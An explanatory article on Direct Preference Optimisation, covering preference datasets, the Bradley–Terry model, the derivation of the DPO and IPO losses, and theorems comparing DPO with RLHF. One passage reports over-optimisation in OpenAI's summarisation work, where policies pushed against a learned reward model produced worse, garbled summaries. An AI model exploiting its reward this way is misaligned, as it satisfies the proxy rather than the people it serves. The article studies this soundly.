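# Direct Preference Optimisation and related objectives: how preference datasets train language models

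## Preference datasets and the background to training on them

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a better (chosen) response and a worse (rejected) response. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced DPO as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), until then the most successful way of using such comparisons. Researchers have since proposed related losses (quantities that training minimises) that use the same pairs. DPO does not train a separate reward model or generate text during training, so everything the model learns at this stage about good and bad answers comes from the pairs.

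### Language models and log-probabilities

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for each token that could come next (Xu, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). A program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating until it draws an end marker. This produces a whole response, so the model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt. A model viewed this way is called a policy, written π(y | x) for the probability of response y to prompt x.

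The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here y_t is the token at position t and y_{<t} is the sequence of tokens before it. Suppose a response has three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Its probability is 0.01, and its log-probability is −0.69 − 1.61 − 2.30, or about −4.6. Every further token adds a term that is zero or negative. A good answer of 300 tokens can therefore have a far lower log-probability than a bad answer of ten, which makes raw log-probabilities a poor basis for comparing responses of different lengths.

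### Supervised fine-tuning and the gradient step

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual first step in turning a pretrained model into an assistant. The developer supplies prompts with example responses, and training raises the log-probability of each response given its prompt. The loss for a prompt x and response y is −log π(y | x), which is zero if the model assigns y a probability of 1 and grows as that probability falls.

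Training lowers the loss through many small gradient steps. The gradient lists, for every parameter in the model, how fast the loss changes as that parameter changes. In the simplest version, each step moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta \, \text{loss}$$

The learning rate η sets how far the parameters move. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of openly documented models, gives typical values. The version with 8 billion parameters used a learning rate of 0.000005, batches of 128 examples and two passes over the data.

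A training step on one example also changes the probabilities of other responses. The probabilities of all responses to a prompt sum to one, so raising the probability of one response lowers the total for the others. All responses also depend on the same parameters, so a step can raise or lower the probability of text that appears nowhere in the dataset. Much of the later argument about preference training is about which responses gain the probability that others lose.

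SFT provides no way to mark a response as bad. It also needs someone to supply a good one, and Rafailov and colleagues point out that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. A person who could not write a good summary of an article may still quickly tell which of two summaries is better.

### What a pair contains and who makes it

The following pair is an invented example, complete in the form that a training program reads.

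| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Why do we see lightning before we hear thunder? |
| Chosen response | Light from the flash reaches you almost at once, while the sound needs about three seconds for each kilometre. |
| Rejected response | The lightning happens first and the thunder forms a few seconds later. |

Suppose the chosen response in a pair is correct and the rejected one is wrong, but the chosen response is also longer, contains a figure and addresses the reader as "you". The pair does not show which of these differences led to the label. Over many pairs, features unrelated to the label should roughly cancel out, but a feature that regularly accompanies the better response will not, whether or not anyone meant to reward it.

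The earliest preference datasets came from human raters. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) used 60,000 human labels for summarisation. OpenAI had asked the raters only to check accuracy, but they preferred summaries that copied whole sentences from the source, and the models learned to copy. *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, describes a successor project in which the company supervised its raters much more closely. OpenAI's shorter account of the same work, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, mentions that the company paid about 80 contractors by the hour, held video calls with them and checked how often they agreed with the researchers. Each contractor compared two summaries of a Reddit post and picked one. They tended to pick the longer one, and the models' summaries grew to the maximum permitted length.

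Human comparison is slow and expensive, so many developers now use a language model as the judge. The best-known dataset of this type is *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), which contains 63,967 prompts from six public sources and 255,864 responses. For each prompt, four models wrote responses, drawn at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from GPT-4 to much weaker systems. GPT-4 then scored the four responses side by side, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and wrote a rationale for each score.

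Tulu 3 turns scores into preference pairs by averaging each response's four scores, taking the response with the highest average as chosen, and drawing the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. Some pairs therefore set an excellent answer against a terrible one and others set it against a near equal, but the label is the same in both cases. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) surveys work showing that AI judges are also biased towards long answers, answers in certain positions in the prompt, and answers from models of their own family.

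Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, use model size instead of a judge as a proxy for quality. They generate every chosen response with one model and every rejected response with a smaller model from the same family, for instance Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters for the chosen responses and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion for the rejected ones. The smaller model will sometimes give the better answer, so some pairs are mislabelled, but the procedure is cheap because it avoids paying for a judge. Geng and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o's judgements for the Tulu 3 data cost about 10,000 US dollars.

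### The main public datasets

According to *When Data is the Algorithm*, a study of open preference datasets, most developers of frontier models do not disclose their preference pairs. Research on how pairs shape models therefore relies on a few public datasets. The sizes below come from Cui and colleagues for the first three rows, *Tulu 3* for the next two, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) for the Dolci sets. The Allen Institute for AI built the Dolci sets for its Olmo 3 models.

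| Dataset | Size | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries | 92,858 pairs | Human raters |
| Anthropic Helpful | 118,263 pairs | Human raters |
| UltraFeedback | 63,967 prompts, 340,025 possible pairs | GPT-4 scores |
| Tulu 3 mix, 8B model | 271,409 pairs | Mainly GPT-4o scores |
| Tulu 3 mix, 70B model | 334,302 pairs | Mainly GPT-4o scores |
| Dolci Think DPO | 200,000 pairs | Model size: Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B |
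| Dolci Instruct DPO | 259,922 pairs | Model size for about half, a GPT judge for most of the rest |

The Tulu 3 mixes extend the UltraFeedback recipe with newer models and more prompts, including prompts with added formatting constraints. In 19,444 of the pairs, one response comes from the Tulu SFT model, which DPO then trains. Tulu 3 calls these pairs on-policy. In the stricter sense of the term, the model generates on-policy pairs during training, with new samples after each update. The Tulu 3 pairs stay fixed once training begins, so the whole mix is offline in this sense.

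Dolci Think DPO is for training a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and both of the dataset's source models do the same. Dolci Instruct DPO is for a model that answers directly. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks it down into 125,000 pairs from a stronger and a weaker model, 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 judged from the responses of a pool of 23 models, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. For the judged pairs, Ettinger and colleagues departed from the older recipe to widen the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. They included responses from weak models in every set of candidates and always used the worst response as the rejected one.

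These collections are not fully independent, because they share prompts. UltraFeedback prompts account for 41,635 pairs in the Tulu 3 mixes, 32,778 in Dolci Think DPO and 22,303 in Dolci Instruct DPO, with new responses generated for each dataset. A finding that holds in all four collections is therefore weaker evidence than one that holds across four unrelated sets of prompts.

### From labels to rewards: the Bradley–Terry model

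A label says which response won and not by how much. To learn from labels, most methods assume that each response has a hidden numerical reward r(x, y) and that the chance of winning depends on the difference between two rewards. The sigmoid function turns that difference into a probability:

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

It gives 0.5 at zero, approaches 1 for large positive numbers and approaches 0 for large negative ones. The Bradley–Terry model is the assumption that

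$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

If the first response has a reward of 3 and the second a reward of 2, the gap is 1 and the first wins 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Rewards of 103 and 102 would again give 73%, because only the difference enters the formula. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the absolute level of reward for a prompt, a fact that DPO's derivation uses.

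The Bradley–Terry assumption can be false. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, it requires A to beat C 88% of the time. No set of rewards can fit a group of raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Bradley–Terry also treats each label as a random draw, so the weaker response should sometimes win. That never happens in datasets that pair responses from a stronger and a weaker language model and always label the stronger model's response as the winner. Training on such pairs can still work, but the rewards it implies no longer describe anyone's preferences.

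### The two-stage method

RLHF, as Rafailov and colleagues lay it out, starts from an SFT model and uses the pairs in two stages. The developer first trains a reward model, usually a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number in place of a next-token distribution. Its loss on a pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

The loss is 0.31 when the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores it 1 point below. Minimising the average loss over all pairs means finding the rewards that make the observed labels most probable under the Bradley–Terry model.

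In the second stage, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more likely. But the reward model was trained on a limited range of text, and its scores become unreliable outside that range. OpenAI tested this in the summarisation project by optimising policies increasingly strongly against the reward model and asking the raters to judge the summaries, which got worse past a certain point. In an example published with this finding, the summary of a post by a man who wonders whether he can take up gymnastics at 28 begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby".

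The standard protection is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model π_ref, and trains the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x, y)\,] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

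The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over responses that the policy itself produces. Beta (β) sets how heavily the objective penalises divergence from the reference model. Take a prompt with only two possible responses, with rewards 1 and 0, and a reference model that gives each a probability of one half. A policy that matches the reference model scores 0.5. A policy that always gives the better response has a reward of 1 but a divergence of log 2, about 0.69. After the penalty, it scores 0.93 with β at 0.1, but only 0.31 with β at 1, which is worse than matching the reference model. With β still at 1, a policy that gives the better response 80% of the time has a divergence of only 0.19 and scores 0.61. The penalty thus allows improvement but discourages the policy from putting all its probability on one response, which also helps to keep its answers varied.

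Developers do not always keep the penalty. Ettinger and colleagues dropped it from the reinforcement learning that follows DPO in Olmo 3 and saw neither instability nor over-optimisation. Much of the reward came from programs that check answers to mathematics and coding problems, which are harder to exploit than a learned reward model.

In OpenAI's summarisation project, raters preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to that of a 12-billion-parameter supervised model. However, reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter version took about 320 GPU-days, and RLHF needs a reward model, a policy that generates text throughout training, and careful tuning of both. DPO starts from the same Bradley–Terry assumption and the same penalised objective, but replaces reward modelling and reinforcement learning with one loss on the preference pairs.

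### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about how preference pairs affect a model comes from proofs, training experiments and observation of released models and datasets. A proof can establish exactly which policy minimises a loss, or whether a gradient step makes a given response more or less likely. It holds for every dataset that meets its assumptions, but these often include unlimited data or a policy that can represent any distribution, and real training runs have neither. Experiments provide the best available evidence of cause, because researchers change the loss or the pairs, keep the rest of the set-up fixed and measure the difference. However, the results may not hold for other models, sizes or settings. Released models and datasets show what developers do at full scale, but they seldom isolate a cause, because two released models usually differ in their pretraining, SFT data and preference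 pairs at the same time.

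## How the DPO loss is derived from reward maximisation

The second stage of RLHF is a search for the policy with the highest penalised reward. This problem has an exact solution on paper, and Rafailov and colleagues built DPO on it. Rearranging the solution gives a reward for any policy, so a developer can train the policy directly with the loss that would have trained the reward model.

The table works through a prompt with three possible responses and β set at 0.5. The derivation explains the last three columns.

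| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward/β) | Optimal probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.171 | −0.535 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 2.217 | 0.760 | 0.465 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.069 | −0.535 |

### The policy that maximises the penalised reward

For one prompt, the reward and the penalty combine into a single average:

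$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Dividing by −β turns this into a quantity to minimise:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp(r(x, y)/\beta)}\right]$$

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution, but its values need not sum to one. Their sum is the partition function Z(x), which comes to 2.917 in the example. Dividing by it gives a proper distribution:

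$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The original objective then equals

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The policy does not affect the first term. The divergence in the second term is never negative, and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π*, with a score of β log Z(x).

In the example, B's extra point of reward multiplies its probability by e², about 7.39, before rescaling. A and C have equal rewards, so their probabilities stay in a ratio of five to two. The optimal policy scores 0.535 on the objective, compared with 0.3 for the reference model and 0.398 for a policy that always gives B. If β were 1, the multiplier would be 2.72 and B's final probability would be 54%.

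The formula is older than DPO, but nobody can apply it directly to a language model because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens. Reinforcement learning instead approaches π* by trial and error.

### From the optimal policy to a loss on pairs

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

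The first term is the implicit reward. For B it is 0.465, and adding β log Z(x), which is 0.535, recovers the true reward of 1. The partition function is still unknown in practice, but it contributes the same constant to every response to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so the constant cancels. B's implicit reward exceeds A's by 0.465 + 0.535 = 1, exactly as the true rewards do. With ρ(y) as shorthand for the ratio of π* to π_ref on response y, the chance that one response beats another becomes

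$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_1) - \beta \log \rho(y_2)\big)$$

The last step replaces the unknown π* with the policy in training, and looks for the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. The result is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta h)\big], \qquad h = \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}$$

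The average is over the preference pairs, h is the log-ratio gap, and βh is the implicit reward margin. The DPO loss is the reward model's loss from the two-stage method, except that implicit rewards replace the outputs of a separate network. Each pair requires four log-probabilities, two from the policy and two from the frozen reference model.

Training usually starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so every gap is zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. At the optimum in the example, B's margin over A is 1 and the average loss on their comparisons is 0.582. No policy can achieve a lower average loss on these comparisons, because the labels are noisy. If B always won, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew without limit, a problem that motivated the IPO loss.

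### Which rewards a policy can represent

DPO restricts rewards to the form β log(π/π_ref). Rafailov and colleagues show that this involves no loss of generality by grouping rewards into equivalence classes. Two reward functions are equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards imply the same win rates and have the same optimal policy under the KL penalty, so neither stage of RLHF can distinguish them.

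Theorem 1 of the DPO paper states that if β is positive and the reference model gives every response a probability above zero, every equivalence class contains a reward of the form β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π. The paper also proves that each class contains only one such reward, the one whose partition function equals 1. In the example, its values are −0.535, 0.465 and −0.535.

In the theorem, π can be any distribution. The theorem proves that a suitable policy exists, but not that a given network can represent it or that training will find it.

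### When DPO and RLHF share a solution

Suppose raters compare A with B and A with C an unlimited number of times, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. The average loss on each pair is lowest when σ(βh) equals the true win rate, that is, when the implicit reward margin equals the true difference in reward. The A–B comparisons then fix B's probability at 4.43 times A's, and the A–C comparisons fix C's at 0.4 times A's. Since the three probabilities sum to one, they must be 0.171 for A, 0.760 for B and 0.069 for C. RLHF with a perfect reward model and perfect optimisation reaches the same policy.

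This argument requires that the preference labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and that there are enough of them to determine the true win rates. The compared pairs must also link all the responses, either directly or through other responses, and the policy must be able to assign the required probabilities.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds another condition, claiming that the two objectives are equivalent if and only if the RLHF optimum gives each preferred response a higher probability than its rival. The "only if" part is too strong. With reference probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 and the same rewards and β, the RLHF optimum gives A 68% and B only 28%, although B is better. The DPO loss still has its minimum at the same policy, because the cancellation holds whichever response ends up more probable. The paper does establish that neither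 method guarantees a policy that favours the better response. Both reward improvement relative to the reference model, so a strong initial bias can remain after training.

### Preferences that fit no reward

Suppose response A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 73% of the time, with equal numbers of each comparison. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. DPO then leaves the policy at the reference model, and so does RLHF, because changing the policy cannot increase a constant reward. Both methods therefore lose the strong regularities in the labels. With unequal numbers of comparisons, the fitted rewards would lean towards the preferences in the most common pairs.

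Dropping the Bradley–Terry assumption therefore undermines both RLHF and DPO. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2025) proves that the two methods have the same solutions on any dataset, however its labels arose, if the reward model can express exactly the same rewards as the policy does implicitly and the policy that best fits the data lies within the policy class. Without the Bradley–Terry assumption, the methods still share a solution under these conditions, but it can no longer be assumed to be the policy people want.

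Swamy and colleagues regard preference cycles as a likely result of pooling raters with different views. Pooling also hides simpler disagreements. If half the raters always want the short answer and half always want the long one, the labels look the same as if no rater cared about length. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference learning, cites a result that pairwise comparisons cannot in general identify such groups, and that recovering them takes rankings of three or more responses.

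### Pairs that leave responses out

Without the A–C comparisons, the A–B pairs in the example still fix the ratio between the probabilities of A and B, but nothing fixes the probability of C. A policy with probabilities of 0.018, 0.082 and 0.900 has the same average loss as the true optimum, yet it gives the worthless response C nine times out of ten. Its score on the penalised objective is −0.51, below the untrained model's 0.3.

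An RLHF reward model has no information about C either. But if its outputs stay between 0 and 1, C's reward can at most equal B's, and the resulting policy gives C a probability between 7% and 35%. RLHF applies the KL penalty to the policy's own samples, so it penalises a move towards C even though no pair contains C, whereas the DPO loss includes only responses in the dataset.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turn this contrast into theorems. Their central condition, global coverage, requires a constant K such that

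$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le K \quad \text{for every policy } \pi \text{, prompt } x \text{ and response } y$$

The analysis assumes that the pairs come from the reference model, so global coverage means that the data could include any response a trained policy might produce. Under this condition, DPO's shortfall from the best achievable score is at most proportional to K√ε, where ε is the mean squared error of its implicit rewards on the reference model's responses. Without it, a policy can have a small error on those responses and still score minus infinity. In the counterexample, the reference model never produces one of three responses. Slight errors on the other two leave the policy some probability of producing the third, which makes the KL divergence infinite.

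RLHF needs weaker coverage than DPO. If the reward model's outputs never exceed R in absolute value, the KL divergence of the resulting policy from the reference model is at most 2R/β, so the data only has to cover policies within that distance. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this result depends on the bound, because RLHF with unbounded rewards fails on the same counterexample. Their separation between RLHF and DPO is therefore consistent with the theorem of Swamy and colleagues, which holds regardless of coverage but assumes matching sets of rewards. That assumption fails when the reward model is bounded, because DPO's implicit reward is unbounded.

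For real language models, the theorems are better for diagnosing failures than for guaranteeing performance. A softmax output gives every response some probability, so K is finite, but a single response with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ raises K to at least 10⁵⁰ and makes the bound too loose to be useful. The constant for RLHF can also be exponentially large. The counterexample shows only that a disastrous policy can fit the covered responses well. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) object that nobody has shown that DPO would return that policy.

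Shared parameters also constrain responses outside the data, sometimes helpfully. Song and colleagues construct a small linear model in which the pairs contain only inferior responses, and DPO can still raise the probability of a better response it has never seen. To limit drift from the reference model, they propose Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which adds a KL penalty measured on fresh, unlabelled samples from the policy. On a summarisation task with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, HyPO reduced the divergence from 44.9 to 27.1, so part of the drift came from regularising only on the dataset.

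The assumption holds even less well for public datasets, because most of their responses come from models other than the one being trained. When the source model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen responses to bring it closer to the data.

### Policies that cannot express the optimum

Theorem 1 assumes that a policy can set every response's probability freely. A real model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so changing one probability changes others. This makes DPO a misspecified estimator, meaning that it fits data with a family of models that does not include the truth. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO then selects, from the reward functions its policy can express, the one whose predicted win rates are closest to the true ones, with each comparison weighted by its frequency in the dataset.

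Their example has a best, a middling and a bad response, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the three responses probabilities proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where each response has probability 1/3 and the expected reward is 1. Raising the probability of the middling response lowers that of the best one. The outcome depends on which comparisons the dataset contains, even though the labels follow Bradley–Terry exactly, data are unlimited, optimisation is perfect and K is only 3. The following values for β = 5 show this dependence.

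| Training | θ | Probability of best response | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, only middling against bad | 0.200 | 0.269 | 0.940 |
| DPO, equal numbers of all three comparisons | −0.085 | 0.362 | 1.030 |
| DPO, only best against middling | −0.100 | 0.367 | 1.035 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −0.111 | 0.371 | 1.039 |

In the first row, every label distribution is correct, and the middling response is better than the bad one. But the policy can fit this preference only by taking probability from the best response, which lowers its expected reward below its starting value. RLHF with the true reward cannot make this error because it can always choose the reference model, which incurs no KL penalty. Any policy that scores higher on the penalised objective must therefore have at least as high an expected reward as the reference model.

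One parameter for three responses is an extreme restriction. The general analysis also assumes a large β, which keeps the policy near the reference model, whereas the original DPO experiments used a default of 0.1. The example proves that clean labels and full coverage are not enough to prevent a reversal, but it does not show how often reversals happen in large models. Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number for each response in the data to account for the part of the reward that the policy cannot represent. AuxDPO improved accuracy by more than DPO did in all twelve of their comparisons, on models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. These results are consistent with misspecification in models of realistic size, although the extra variables could help for other reasons.

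Reward models also have limits. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) work out which method performs best under exact optimisation, measured by the true reward minus the KL penalty.

| Reward model can express the true reward | Policy can express the optimum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO are equal |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good, sometimes strictly better |
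| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good, sometimes strictly better |
| No | No | Either can win; they are equal if both have the same set of rewards |

In the second row, generating fresh pairs during DPO training does not always close the gap. Shi and colleagues expect this case to be more common than the third because a policy's task is harder than a reward model's. A reward model scores a finished response, while a policy has to give each token a probability that reflects the rewards of all the continuations the reference model might generate after it.

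### Limited data and what reinforcement learning adds

The same difference between scoring and generating affects how many pairs each method needs. Shi and colleagues analyse a task with two-token responses in which the reward for the first token depends on only k of d features. A reward model can exploit this sparsity, so its squared error with n pairs shrinks roughly as k log(d)/n. DPO has to learn the reward mixed with the value of what follows, which destroys the sparsity, so its error cannot shrink faster than about d/n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, these rates are 69/n for the reward model and 1,000/n for DPO, ignoring constants.

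The proof's faster rate depends on an estimator that restricts the number of non-zero weights, which generally takes a lot of computation. The guaranteed error of the more efficient alternative falls only as 1/√n, which doesn't guarantee an advantage over DPO at the large sample sizes for which the lower bound on DPO holds. In small experiments with GPT-2 Large and 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, Shi and colleagues nevertheless found that ordinary reward models learned more from scarce data than DPO's implicit ones.

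Swamy and colleagues note that a reward model trained on a set of pairs contains no more information about human preferences than the pairs do, and adds none when it labels new samples from the policy. Their theorem shows that training through a reward model and training directly on the pairs are equivalent, yet using a reward model worked better in their summarisation experiments. They trained a reward model and a DPO policy from the same checkpoint and the same pairs, drew 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, and ran DPO again on the summaries that the reward model ranked highest and lowest. This second round improved the policy without any new human labels.

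Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A simple reward can be learned from relatively few pairs, and reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO has to search all policies. If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing, and they tested two such cases. For two-word summaries, the extra round of training on the policy's own samples added at most about one percentage point. It added nothing when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary that the judge would have to know. The advantage should also vanish with unlimited data if the explanation is right, but in their experiments it stayed at 10 to 12 points as the training set grew to full size.

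In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) dispute a closely related explanation. They prove that an implicit reward can separate correct from incorrect responses by a margin δ while the policy's chance of producing a correct one rises by no more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With a margin of 1 and β at 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, so a chance that started at 10⁻²⁰ would remain negligible. They also trained a model with a billion parameters to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. The model's implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, against 98.0% for an ordinary reward model, but the model could not generate any correct cycles.

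Learning to judge through a policy therefore does not require learning to generate. Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness of implicit rewards to their reliance on specific tokens. Raising the implicit reward of one response may leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it, whereas an ordinary reward model scores an internal representation that the two phrasings largely share. In their tests, implicit rewards did worse on paraphrased and translated responses but not on new subject areas. This objection weakens the claim that generation makes implicit rewards inaccurate, but it does not explain the two cases in which Swamy and colleagues made the advantage disappear. Both mechanisms may operate.

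### Optima and finite training runs

All the equivalence theorems apply to the policy at the exact minimum of a loss. A training run takes a limited number of small steps and stops at a different point, which depends on the learning rate, the order of the pairs and the model's parameters. DPO also enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution, as Raheja and Pochhi note, while RLHF with an explicit KL penalty applies it at every update.

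Before the loss reaches its minimum, it can fall without the better response becoming more likely. In the original example, if the policy's probabilities for A, B and C move from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the log-ratio gap for a pair in which B is preferred to A rises from 0 to 1.20. The loss falls from 0.693 to 0.437. But B has become less likely, and most of the probability has gone to C, which is not in the pair.

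## Other loss functions for the same pairs

When one response is always preferred, the DPO loss keeps falling as the log-ratio gap grows. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) avoids this by giving the gap a fixed target. Other objectives drop the reference model, correct for response length or accept labels on single responses. Like DPO, these objectives don't require the policy to generate text during training.

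### Why DPO can overfit its labels

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) start from the Bradley–Terry model in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If raters prefer A to B every time, σ(r(A) − r(B)) must equal 1, which requires an infinite difference in reward. The optimal policy multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β), so B's probability falls to zero no matter how heavily β weights the KL penalty.

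In training, β affects only how large the log-ratio gap must be to reach a given loss. A predicted win rate of 99% requires an implicit reward margin of 4.6, which means a log-ratio gap of 46 if β is 0.1 and 4.6 if β is 1. At either setting, a larger gap lowers the loss further.

Few real preferences are unanimous, but small samples often make them look unanimous. If 80% of raters prefer A, three raters will all choose A 51% of the time, and with only one label per pair, every preference looks unanimous. This matters for DPO because its optimum gives zero probability to any response that never wins. When a dataset has one pair per prompt, that includes every rejected response.

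RLHF fits the same Bradley–Terry model, so a perfectly fitted reward model would cause the same failure. In practice, developers regularise their reward models, which then underfit and give finite rewards. Azar and colleagues think this underfitting is crucial to keeping an RLHF policy close to the reference model, and DPO loses it by skipping the reward model. They acknowledge that stopping training early also limits the damage. Their argument therefore establishes what the DPO loss produces if training runs to convergence, but not how close a few passes over the data come to that result.

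### IPO and its fixed target

Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the way RLHF and DPO turn win rates into rewards. They define a more general objective, Ψ-preference optimisation (ΨPO), in which the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \text{ beats } y' \mid x)\big)\big] - \tau \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here μ is the distribution that the dataset's responses come from, τ corresponds to β, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and Ψ(q) is the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), the best policy is the same as for RLHF and DPO. Log-odds grow without limit as q approaches 1, so raising a win rate from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31, while raising it from 50% to 60% adds 0.41.

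IPO sets Ψ(q) = q, so these two improvements count for 0.1 and 0.009. The objective is now the policy's average win rate against μ, minus the KL penalty. The derivation of the optimal policy carries over with a new reward, w(y), which is the chance that y beats a random response from μ. The optimal log-ratio gap between two responses is

$$h^*(y, y') = \frac{w(y) - w(y')}{\tau}$$

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the gap can never exceed 1/τ.

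Nobody knows the true win rates, but the labels can stand in for them. Let I equal 1 if y wins and 0 if it loses. Azar and colleagues prove that fitting the gap to I/τ by least squares gives the same policy as fitting it to the formula above, provided that y and y′ are independent draws from μ. Each pair enters the calculation in both orders. With the chosen response first, the gap is h and its target is 1/τ. With the rejected response first, the gap is −h and its target is 0. Averaging the two squared errors gives

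$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(h - \tfrac{1}{\tau}\big)^2 + h^2\Big] = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2 + \text{constant}$$

and hence the IPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2\right]$$

Suppose the reference model gives A and B a probability of one half each, and A always wins. DPO's optimum gives A 100% at every setting of β. IPO's gives A 99.3% if τ is 0.1, 62% if τ is 1 and 51% if τ is 10. If A's true win rate is 80% and the dataset has many labels for the pair, IPO's optimal gap shrinks to 0.3/τ. With τ at 1, the policy then gives A 57%, compared with 62% after a single label favouring A. Like DPO, IPO cannot distinguish an 80% preference from a certain one using a single label, but its error is small and τ controls the size.

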